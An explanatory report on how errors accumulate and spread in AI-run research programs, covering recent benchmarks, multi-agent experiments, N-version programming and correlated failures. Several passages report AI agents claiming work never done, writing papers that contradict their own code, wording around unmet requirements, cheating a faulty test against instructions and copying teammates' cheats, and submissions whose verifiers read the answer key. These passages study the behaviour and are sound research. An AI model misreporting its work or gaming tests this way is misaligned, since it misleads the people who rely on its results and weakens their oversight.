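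### When a fresh start helps

In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a user repeatedly insist on a wrong answer to a factual question and then withdraw the claim. He tested seven small open models on two sets of questions and counted how many of the 14 combinations of model and question set returned to normal behaviour.

| What followed the false claim | Combinations that recovered |
|---|---|
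| An instruction to ignore it, a retraction or a self-check | 2 or 3 of 14, depending on the method |
| A neutral summary of the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| Removal of the false claims from the context | 14 of 14 |

Removing the false claims was close to guaranteed to produce a perfect score, because the remaining context is almost the same as one that never had them. The failure of the instructions is more informative, because an agent that writes "ignore the earlier result" in a shared file leaves that result where it can still influence the next session. The errors here came from a user, not the model, but Sinha and colleagues found a similar benefit when models could see only the last few turns of their own work.

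A fresh context helps most when the model can answer the question correctly but its own earlier text misleads it. This was true of most of GPT-4's false claims about primes and senators. GPT-4 failed to recognize the other 13% as false even in a new session, so starting again would probably not have helped with those.

Starting a new session does not help if the error carries over. An agent that reads "Method A is better" in its memory still begins with the same false premise. Even without that memory, it would still be using the faulty scorer. Deleting everything also discards sound work, so a program loses less if it can return to the point just before the agent committed itself to the claim.

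New evidence can correct a model's answers even when the false claim stays in its context. When Shnaidman left the whole conversation in place but added trusted information about the question, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. In Kwon's access tests, three models made no mistakes once they could compare the memory with a reliable staff directory. Both experiments supplied a source that was correct by design. In the chatbot program, the nearest equivalent is a hand count of deceptive answers, and a fresh session will include a request for one only if its notes still record that nobody has done the count.

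## What AI-run research programs have shown so far

Nearly all the direct studies of AI-run research date from 2026, and most of them count faulty papers. Such a count cannot establish that errors accumulate across a research program, because each paper's errors may have arisen independently.

### Errors made on sound foundations

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 problems range from plasma physics to quantum computing. Each AI agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a list of the scientist's requirements. The agents had no time limit. When one stopped, the researchers restarted it for up to five rounds so that it could review and improve its work.

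Nine agents each attempted every problem, producing 135 papers. A grading agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra compared each paper with its code and logs and found at least one integrity breach in 114. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had never done. Only one paper was honest and complete, and none met all of the scientist's conditions.

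| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check | Papers that claimed work never done |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| The other six agents together | 0 of 90 | 61 of 90 |

This check is strict, because one failed item fails the whole paper. If passing 90% of the items were enough, GPT-6 Astra would pass on 13 papers and the next two agents on nine each, but the other six agents would still pass on none. GPT-6 Astra also graded its own papers, which may have raised its score.

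Every agent started from a human paper with its code and data, so almost all of these errors are the agents' own. The benchmark resembles the condition in which Noorain and colleagues gave models the correct earlier answers. It doesn't test their other condition, in which each step builds on the model's own earlier work. The chain formula gives a rough estimate for that case. If four in fifteen papers have an integrity failure, as with GPT-6 Astra, there is a 21% chance that five papers in a row are all free of one. However, an integrity failure doesn't always make the main finding false, and a later agent might notice it.

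Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 runs to see why the agents fell short. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently, for example by treating a narrow check as proof that a broad requirement was met. In 34, it noticed an unmet requirement but worded its write-up to avoid the problem instead of going back to fix it. The researchers report drawing this sample from 105 runs, which fits seven agents better than nine, so the two newest agents may be underrepresented.

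One of these runs contains a small case of inherited error. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one size. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, and copied the list of experiments from the launcher instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never run. The agent kept relying on the checker in later reviews, so it missed the omission each time.

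*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on single findings by having them rediscover published results about language models from the research question alone. Even the best agent scored below 50 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The failures came mainly from planning experiments and drawing conclusions, and less from writing or running code. The models tested, such as GPT-5, are now old. The benchmark scores only each agent's final conclusions, so it shows that agents produce wrong findings but not what other agents do with them.

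### Early verdicts that agents did not reopen

A premature conclusion can also shape the rest of a single project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables is given data that no longer resembles what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors. The papers' original authors reviewed the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

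The agents began with hypotheses similar to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. In the second project, the agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours. With 110 hours left before the original deadline, it worked on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the step from a few failed signals to this general claim "a huge leap".

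Everything in that paper depends on the six early rejections, which makes it an example of reuse within a project. The agent had too little evidence to rule out the rejected approaches, but nobody has shown that any of them would have worked, so it is not clear that false results accumulated. The setup also required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had failed to answer the question.

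Criticism did not make the agents reconsider. Over fifteen rounds, the agents' own AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. The AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In the cumulative knowledge process, an agent that finds an error also takes the result out of use. Here the reviewers found errors but nobody took the results out of use, much as in the failed runs where an alarm never led to the removal of wrong information.

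The agents did better with errors in individual results. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent (an agent working for the main one) invented or misreported a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check such work, and it caught all five before the final draft. The count leaves out any case that both the main agent and the people reading its logs missed.

Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown*. The instruction to double-check and the method of inspection may each explain part of the difference. Lee and colleagues' grader compared papers with code and logs item by item, while Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception that made a conclusion more attractive. It is hard to say more from only two projects. A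 repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol ran into nearly all the same problems.

### A society of 936 agents

*A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, November 2026) describes the largest experiment so far, the one in which some agents mistook rate-limit errors for a "collapse" of self-improvement. According to Maier, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat system for twelve weeks. People set the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, most of them experiments on small language models, and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from.

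Some of the results are encouraging. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of announcing them. Agents also recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the numbers in those papers were not miscopied or invented. Recomputing the findings would not reveal a faulty scorer, because the saved files would contain the scorer's wrong counts.

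The agents were much worse at interpreting their numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that there was no effect. Suppose a new method raises accuracy from 60% to 65%, and an agent tests the old and new methods on 100 separate questions each. The difference will fail to reach the usual 5% significance level about nine times in ten. An agent that concludes from such a result that the method has no effect has made an error, even though every number in its paper is correct.

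A false null result could do damage that is hard to trace, because agents that read it may decide not to try the method, and a study that nobody runs doesn't appear in any dependency graph. The 68% figure doesn't show how often this happened or how many of the effects were real.

The agents founded a journal in the final week, and one of its guest editors turned 276 referee criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned a headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor, so a referee's judgement of severity was only a rough guide. Several criticisms can concern the same paper, so these figures don't give the share of papers with an overturned conclusion. Referees also look for weak points, so a randomly chosen claim would probably be overturned less often.

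While the referees were unavailable, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt contained the functions the model was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent found leaked answers in its own submission and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

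The evidence so far concerns errors in single papers. The best evidence on whether papers built on each other's results is that citation chains were no deeper than a random baseline would predict. Citation is an imperfect measure, because an agent can cite a paper without relying on it or rely on one without citing it. Still, there were few long chains through which an error could have spread. In the largest line of work, on how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, most agents built their own test setups, so a fault in one setup would usually have affected only one paper.

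This suggests that errors spread little, but that may change if agents learn to build on one another's work more. In separate controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. If that leader's score were wrong, much of the program would build on the mistake. Brandenberger and colleagues proved that, in a similar situation, errors can survive any amount of checking short of 100%.

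### A cheat that spreads between teammates

An error can spread between agents even when no agent's result depends on another's. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write code for a problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. They could submit correct code and fail the test, report the fault, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass. In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code.

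Alone, 7% of agents cheated. In a team, the result depended on the record, as these figures from separate experiments show.

| What the record contained | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

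The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But rejected cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could see how to pass the test. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

This is the clearest causal evidence that one agent's bad work makes other agents' work worse. The later cheats weren't inherited errors, because the agents were all solving the same problem with their own code and none needed the first cheat as a premise. Fixing the first submission would leave every other cheat in place. A research program that withdraws a bad result and the results that depend on it could therefore miss work that the bad result influenced in this way. The finding also undermines the chain formula's assumption that mistakes in different results are independent.

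The effect was weaker when agents were further removed from the original cheat. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. Fresh agents given only the first agent's written notes cheated 39% of the time. Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Notes of this kind apparently passed on little of the tendency to cheat, although they can still pass on a false finding.

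When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, the number of cheaters fell from 54 to 18 of 84. A warning that an honest agent placed above its own code in the record made almost no difference, with 78 cheaters instead of 81. The two warnings also differed in content and setting, so the comparison does not establish that chat is the better place. It does show that a warning in the shared files may not be enough.

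### Shared work with a reliable final check

The best results from agents that build on one another's work come from mathematics. *The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) introduced an environment where agents read one another's papers, run experiments and publish their findings without a central coordinator. In *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026), agents from several model families used this environment to work on 12 problems where the goal was to find a mathematical object with certain properties, and on two further case studies. They built up a shared literature and found results new to mathematics on five of the 12 problems.

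One of these results concerns how many equal balls can touch a central ball without overlapping. The agents found new arrangements of 604 balls in 11 dimensions. A program checks such an arrangement by confirming that every outer ball touches the central one and that no two outer balls overlap, which takes about 182,000 comparisons. The check doesn't depend on how the agents found the arrangement, so even many mistakes in their shared papers would not affect its result.

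The check makes n in the chain formula very small, because the conclusion depends only on the arrangement and the checking program, not on the papers that led to it. The Station's mathematics is therefore a success for shared agent research but a poor test of whether errors accumulate in it. A false claim in the literature could not produce a false record, but it could have led agents away from a better arrangement, and a check on finished results can't detect that. The agents also wrote theorems to explain their constructions, and those do depend on every step being correct. Wesley released the proofs, all the agents' conversations and the checking code, so others can examine them.

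Most research has no such final check. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) moved the Station closer to ordinary research by setting agents open-ended questions based on three recent machine-learning papers. They added a supervisor and regular periods of reflection to keep the agents exploring without a score to measure their progress. The agents met 62.7% of the rediscovery criteria that the researchers had drawn from the papers, compared with 15.4% for a system of several OpenAI coding agents. This measure counts only the true findings that agents reach, so a program could score well and still have many false findings in its shared literature.

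### Planting an error and following it

Existing studies have measured how often agents make errors, how well they catch some of them, and how readily they copy a teammate's cheat. None has measured ρ, the average number of further wrong results that directly use each wrong result, in a long research program. They also don't show how much of the affected work agents would withdraw after learning of an error. Research programs that run for weeks and build up many layers of results have hardly been tested.

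The most direct test would be to plant an error. Researchers could run 40 copies of the same program, giving half of them a result known to be false and the other half the correct version. In the chatbot program, the planted error could be the scorer that reads only the first 100 words. With a correct scorer, method B comes out ahead. If 18 of the 20 programs with the faulty scorer recommended method A, and only two of the other 20 did, the error would have changed the recommendation in about 16 of the 20 programs that received it.

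The researchers would then use the correct scorer to rerun everything that had used the faulty one. Results that change were false, while those that stay the same had only lost their support, as in experiment B. For each wrong result, the researchers would count the later wrong results that use it directly. These counts give an estimate of ρ if the program has run long enough for most of the work that directly uses its early results to have been done. Finally, they would tell the agents about the fault and see which results the agents withdraw and whether new work still uses them.

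Researchers who plant an error know where it began, whereas the origin of a natural error is hard to identify afterwards. Wang and colleagues compared their own judgements with earlier human labels for 88 failed runs, and in 37 of them they placed the origin of the failure before the step that people had marked as decisive. The two methods define the origin slightly differently, but a planted error has a known origin under either definition.

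The choice of error matters too. In one of Vaid's experiments, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. An artificial-looking error could therefore make a program seem safer than it is. Researchers could instead plant faults that agents have produced, such as the verifier that looked up the answer key. They should also include both errors that rerunning an experiment would expose and errors it would miss, because a program may handle the two differently.

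Each program counts as one observation, however many results it contains, because a single early decision can affect all of them. If agents missed the planted error in every one of 20 programs, their true chance of noticing it could still be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence). Forty programs of 40 papers each would cost about $4,800 at the $3 per paper that Schmidgall and Moor reported, or $120,000 plus the cost of processors with the budget that Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent.

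Two cheaper studies could come first. One would adapt Lee and colleagues' benchmark by giving an agent another agent's paper, code and logs and asking it to extend the work. Some agents would get one of the 114 papers that failed the integrity check, and others would get a corrected version of the same paper. The second study needs no new research by agents because the archive of the 936-agent experiment is public, including its papers, code, reviews and chat logs, as Torres (2026) notes in *No. 036*. Researchers could start from the headline conclusions that the journal's scripts overturned and read every later paper that cites them. They could see whether the agents had used the false conclusion as a premise or only mentioned it, though not what those papers would have found without the error.

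## Repeating work independently, and the problem of shared mistakes

A research program can have several agents derive the same result separately and accept the answer that most of them give. Suppose each of three agents is wrong with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. At least two of them are then wrong with probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³

which is about 3q² when q is small. An error rate of 3% falls to 0.26%. If agents did this for all thirty results behind a conclusion, the chance that every result is correct would rise from 40% to 92%.

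Those figures are correct only if the agents make mistakes independently. A *shared fault*, which engineers call a common-mode fault, is the same mistake made by several workers who are supposed to be independent. If all three agents make the same mistake, they vote unanimously for the wrong answer.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine can compute reliably when every one of its parts sometimes fails. His answer, in lectures that he gave in 1952 and published in 1956, was a qualified yes. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, triplicated the machine and put the three outputs through a part that takes the majority. That part can fail too, with probability ε, so the final output is wrong with probability

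ε + (1 − 2ε)(3q² − 2q³)

With q at 3% and ε at 1%, this is about 1.3%. The output can never be more reliable than the part that counts the votes. In a research program, that part is often another agent judging whether two written conclusions agree, so ε may well be the larger problem.

Without voting, errors build up from layer to layer until the output is no better than a coin toss. If a vote follows every layer and ε is below one in six, the error rate settles at a stable level, which is just over 10% for ε = 8%. If ε is above one in six, the output still drifts towards a coin toss, however good the inputs are.

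Von Neumann's full construction for an arbitrary network required each part's error rate, ε, to be below 0.73%. Each extra layer also roughly tripled the number of parts, so a network ten layers deep would need about 59,000 parts. He called this impractical and switched to a design in which a bundle of many lines carries each signal. A research program can avoid this growth because it can store the majority answer and reuse it, so the whole program takes about three times as much work.

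He also assumed that each part fails independently of all the others, and remarked that dependent failures would be a good deal more realistic.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Parts that wear out at random fit his assumption fairly well, but three copies of a program do not, because they contain the same mistakes and fail on the same inputs. In 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis therefore proposed *N-version programming*, in which N separate teams write a program from the same specification and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs.

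Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently to the same specification also fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The decision depends on 15 conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether certain points fit inside a given circle. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the shared faults Knight and Leveson were looking for. They then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

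The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average was about 700 failures in a million. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight of the 27 programs failed.

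Contact between the students can't easily explain this, since every shared fault that Knight and Leveson identified in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between the points may be zero but forgot that it may also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because an earlier project had already removed its ambiguities.

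About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. One possible reason is that ordinary testing removes one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions. If so, errors that survive a first check in research will be shared between agents more often than errors in general, and the agents will benefit less from repeating work that has already passed that check.

### Why separate teams fail together

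A model by two NASA researchers explains how programs can fail together even when their authors never meet. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, define θ(x) as the share of all possible teams whose program would fail on the input x. Two teams that work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

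Programs fail independently only if the variance in difficulty is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, programs fail together more often than you would expect from their average failure rates.

In each row of this invented example, a single team is wrong 3% of the time on average:

| Difficulty of the inputs | Majority of three teams wrong | Majority of very many teams wrong |
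|---|---|---|
| 3% of teams fail on every input | 0.26% | Almost never |
| 21% fail on a tenth of inputs, 1% on the rest | 1.2% | Almost never |
| 60% fail on a twentieth of inputs, none on the rest | 3.2% | 5% |

In the last row, most teams fail on the hard inputs, so a vote overrules the minority that got them right. Adding more teams makes this worse. Even without such inputs, assuming independence can lead to an underestimate of how many programs are needed. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, which uses assumed difficulties, five programs would be enough for a failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but seventeen are actually needed.

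A research program can stop and investigate when agents disagree, whereas an aircraft in flight needs an answer at once. Swedish railways compared the results of pairs of programs and turned the signals red if they differed. In the second row of the table, two agents are both wrong 0.45% of the time and disagree about 5% of the time. Accepting only the results on which two agents agree, and investigating the rest, therefore lets through fewer than half as many errors as a vote of three.

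Teams can also be made to work differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. Suppose two methods have the error rates in the second row of the table. If the same tenth of inputs is hard for both, they fail together 0.45% of the time. If a different tenth is hard for each, they fail together only 0.05% of the time, less than the 0.09% expected if their errors were independent. Using different methods can therefore reduce shared errors more than using separate workers, but only if different inputs are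 hard for each method.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), using the original specification but with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models, running in five agent systems, with three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 admission tests.

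More than half of the 48 programs never failed in a million tests. Among the others, two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using a different language or agent system did not reliably make failures independent. The 13 Pascal programs alone failed together on 419 inputs, when fewer than three would be expected.

The most common mistake was in calculating the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than necessary. A less common mistake came from an ambiguity about how to measure an angle. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but the circle mistake seems to have come more from difficult geometry than from unclear instructions.

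They then formed every possible group of three programs and took majority votes.

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million tests | 387 | 131 |
| Share that never failed | 56% | 68% |
| Failures of the worst | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting clearly helped, but the averages overstate how well it handled shared faults. One very bad program caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. The published counts also imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Nearly a third of the groups contained at least two of these 18 programs and therefore failed on all 419 inputs.

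### Measuring how far models share mistakes

In July 2026, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues covered many more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, the expected overlap is F₁F₂/T. Two programs that each fail six of thirty tests would share 1.2 failures on average if their failures were independent, so sharing all six is strong evidence of dependence.

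On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs had failures that overlapped significantly more than expected by chance, and on extreme inputs 72% did. The calculation treats all tests of the same kind as equally hard, so some of this overlap may come from harder tests rather than a shared way of thinking. The difference matters for explaining the failures, but a vote goes wrong in either case.

Nogueira and colleagues also compared the benefit of voting with the benefit expected if the programs were independent. The share of problems solved completely rose from 88% for one program to 90% with a vote of three and 91% with a vote of five. The next table shows what fraction of the possible gain a vote of three achieved for programs that had something in common and for programs that did not.

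| What the three programs did or did not share | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, while changing the prompt did very little, even though one of the three prompt styles asked for unconventional solutions. The best pairing, OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five, while some pairs of weak models gained almost nothing.

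No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of the problems on which its programs had passed the basic tests, and the strongest pair solved 97%. The experiment by Ron and colleagues is consistent with this, since none of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex ever failed. Both studies used models that are no longer among the best, and stronger models in the July study had less in common with other models. But each strong model's own attempts still failed together, so repeating work with only the best model is unlikely to help much.

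Errors that look different can have the same cause. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying fault. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged. Two research reports can likewise differ in wording, code and numbers and still rest on the same misconception.

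### Voting at every step

Agents can also vote on each step of a long task instead of once at the end. In 2025, a system called MAKER used this approach to solve the 20-disc Towers of Hanoi puzzle in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. For each move, it queried a language model repeatedly until one answer led the others by a set number of votes.

A vote at the end would have been useless. If each move has a 1% chance of error, practically every complete attempt contains thousands of mistakes, so there is no correct attempt to vote for. With a vote at every move, and wrong votes that all agree with one another, an answer that must lead by k votes is wrong with probability

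1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^k)

For q = 1% and a lead of four, this is about one in a hundred million, which gives a 99% chance of completing all the moves correctly.

The calculation assumes that the right answer is the model's most likely answer at every step. If the model usually picks the wrong move in even one of the million positions, more votes make that move more certain to win, and the solution fails. The puzzle carries unusually little risk of this because a simple rule gives every next move, so no step is much harder than another. Such even difficulty is close to the one condition under which errors can be independent in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

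The puzzle also starts from a known position, and each step has a short answer that a program can compare exactly. Some research tasks, such as copying numbers from a thousand tables, are similar. Choosing a hypothesis or deciding what an experiment implies is unlike the puzzle because two good answers may differ in wording and substance, and the difficulty varies greatly from one decision to the next.

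### Repeating a derivation from the same premises

In the chatbot program, every rerun of experiment A uses the faulty scorer and gives the same wrong count. A vote among three agents would therefore be unanimous, even if each agent ran on a different model.

Repetition removes only the errors that agents make independently, and only in the step they repeat. Suppose a conclusion depends on thirty results, each with a 3% chance of error. If three independent agents derive only the last result, the chance that everything is correct rises from 40% to 41%. To reach the 92% given earlier, agents have to repeat all thirty, including the scorer.

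A review can have the same limitation. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that reviewing agents often see the same trail of evidence as the agent that wrote the report. They can check whether the report is consistent with that evidence, but they tend to miss errors that arose before it. In one of their examples, The AI Scientist, a system that carries out experiments and writes papers, was asked to train neural networks with fewer resources without losing accuracy. Its new method was more accurate but used more resources, and the paper still presented it as more efficient, with accuracy as the main evidence. A reviewer that compared the paper only with its own reported measurements would find nothing wrong. The reviewer would have to compare the paper with the original aim to see that the agent had measured the wrong thing.

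Rasheed and colleagues argue this without measuring how often such reviews fail. But in the 936-agent experiment, the agent that edited the journal found the three serious faults by reading the submissions' code, which fits their view that a reviewer needs to see more than the author's account.

### What to vary

Agents can repeat a piece of work with a different model, method, set of data or question, and each change can expose different mistakes.

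| What changes | Example in the chatbot program | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except chance | The same model reruns experiment A | Occasional slips | The model's habitual mistakes |
| Model | Another company's model reruns experiment A | One model's habits | The faulty scorer |
| Method | Someone reads whole answers and counts the deceptive ones | The faulty scorer | Unsuitable test questions |
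| Data | The scorer counts deceptive answers to 1,000 new questions | A result peculiar to the old questions | The faulty scorer, if answers are still long |
| Question | People report whether the chatbot misled them in real tasks | A test that measures the wrong thing | Deception that people don't notice |

Changing the model is the easiest option and has the best direct evidence, though even different models achieved less than half the gain that independence would bring. Changing the method can do more because it can remove a faulty premise, as Poincaré's proof of Enriques's theorem by analysis did. The method probably has to be assigned explicitly, because Knight and Leveson let their students choose their own methods and still got shared faults, and asking models to be unconventional barely helped. An instruction such as "count by hand, without using the scorer" makes it harder for agents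 to drift back to the same approach.

How much new data helps depends on the fault. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a test in which researchers took inputs that had made Knight and Leveson's programs fail, changed them slightly and ran the programs again. The chance of a second failure ranged from zero to 99% across the faults. Some faults affect only a few isolated inputs, while others affect nearly all similar inputs. The scorer's fault is of the second kind for any chatbot that gives long answers.

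Asking a different question resembles what engineers call *functional diversity*. For example, aircraft carry instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical principles, so a mistake about one principle does not affect all the readings. In research, this means checking something else that should be true if the result is right. Unlike the other changes, this can reveal that the original test was a bad measure of what the program was meant to find out.

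If one agent misunderstands the company's request and writes the brief for all the others, they will inherit its misunderstanding whatever models and methods they use. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project that dealt with this by preparing two independent specifications and comparing them before anyone wrote the programs. A research program could likewise have two agents write separate plans from the original request, and resolve the differences before the research begins.

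Working separately can also make some mistakes harder to prevent. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps protect against mistakes in the requirements. Agents face a similar trade-off, since a shared forum spreads useful ideas as well as errors. One compromise is for agents to finish and record their own answers before reading anyone else's.

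Confirming that the separation has worked is also hard. Showing with 99% confidence that two agents are both wrong on fewer than one in a thousand results takes about 4,600 results with no joint error, by the arithmetic that Littlewood and colleagues give for testing a single program. Somebody also has to know the right answers, because the agents may agree on a wrong one. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. Most research can tolerate a higher error rate, but few research programs have thousands of results with known answers. The rest have no good basis for multiplying their agents' error rates together, whether the agents repeat one result or produce different results in support of one conclusion.

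## How many agreeing results can add up to false confidence

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new AI system is safe, and its agents carry out ten studies. Each study gives a favourable result with probability 0.9 if the system is safe and 0.3 if it is not, and all ten results are favourable. By Bayes' rule, each favourable result triples the odds that the system is safe. If the studies are independent, the ten results multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and a company that started from even odds should be 99.998% confident that the system is safe.

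Now suppose that all ten studies assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and that this assumption has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, each study gives a favourable result with probability 0.9 whether or not the system is safe. A safe system still gets ten favourable results with probability 0.9¹⁰. An unsafe one gets them with probability

0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰

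The first term is tiny, so an unsafe system is about a fifth as likely as a safe one to pass every study. So if a system passes them all, the odds that it is safe are about 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

| Favourable studies | Confidence if they are independent | Confidence if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 68% |
| 3 | 96% | 81% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 83% |
| 10 | 99.998% | 83% |

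More studies of the same kind cannot raise confidence above 83%, because they only reduce the chance that an unsafe system passed by luck, which is already negligible after five studies. One extra study that does not rely on the assumption would raise confidence to 94%. Testing the assumption enough to reduce the chance that it is false to 2% would raise confidence to 98%. The ceiling also depends on how confident the company was beforehand, and one that had good reason to start at 90% would end at 98%.

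The assumption is as damaging as the faulty scorer in the chatbot program, but harder to find because no agent produced it as a result. All ten studies may have sound data, correct code and honest reports.

A long run of only favourable results can even lower confidence. In the example, studies with a false assumption still give an unfavourable result a tenth of the time. If they always gave a favourable one, confidence would peak at 78% after three favourable results, then fall to 71% after ten and 60% after twenty. A sound test of a safe system would occasionally give an unfavourable result, so a long run without one suggests that the test would give a favourable result whether or not the system is safe.

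*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models the same effect in police line-ups. It assumes that 52% of witnesses pick out a guilty suspect and 13% pick out an innocent one, but that a badly run line-up leads 90% of witnesses to the suspect, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If 1% of line-ups are badly run, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. AI studies could usefully run the same tests on a system already known to be unsafe. If that system passes them all, a perfect record from its successor is only weak evidence that the successor is safe.

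### The chance that the argument itself is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general formula for this problem. Let X be a catastrophe and A the event that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

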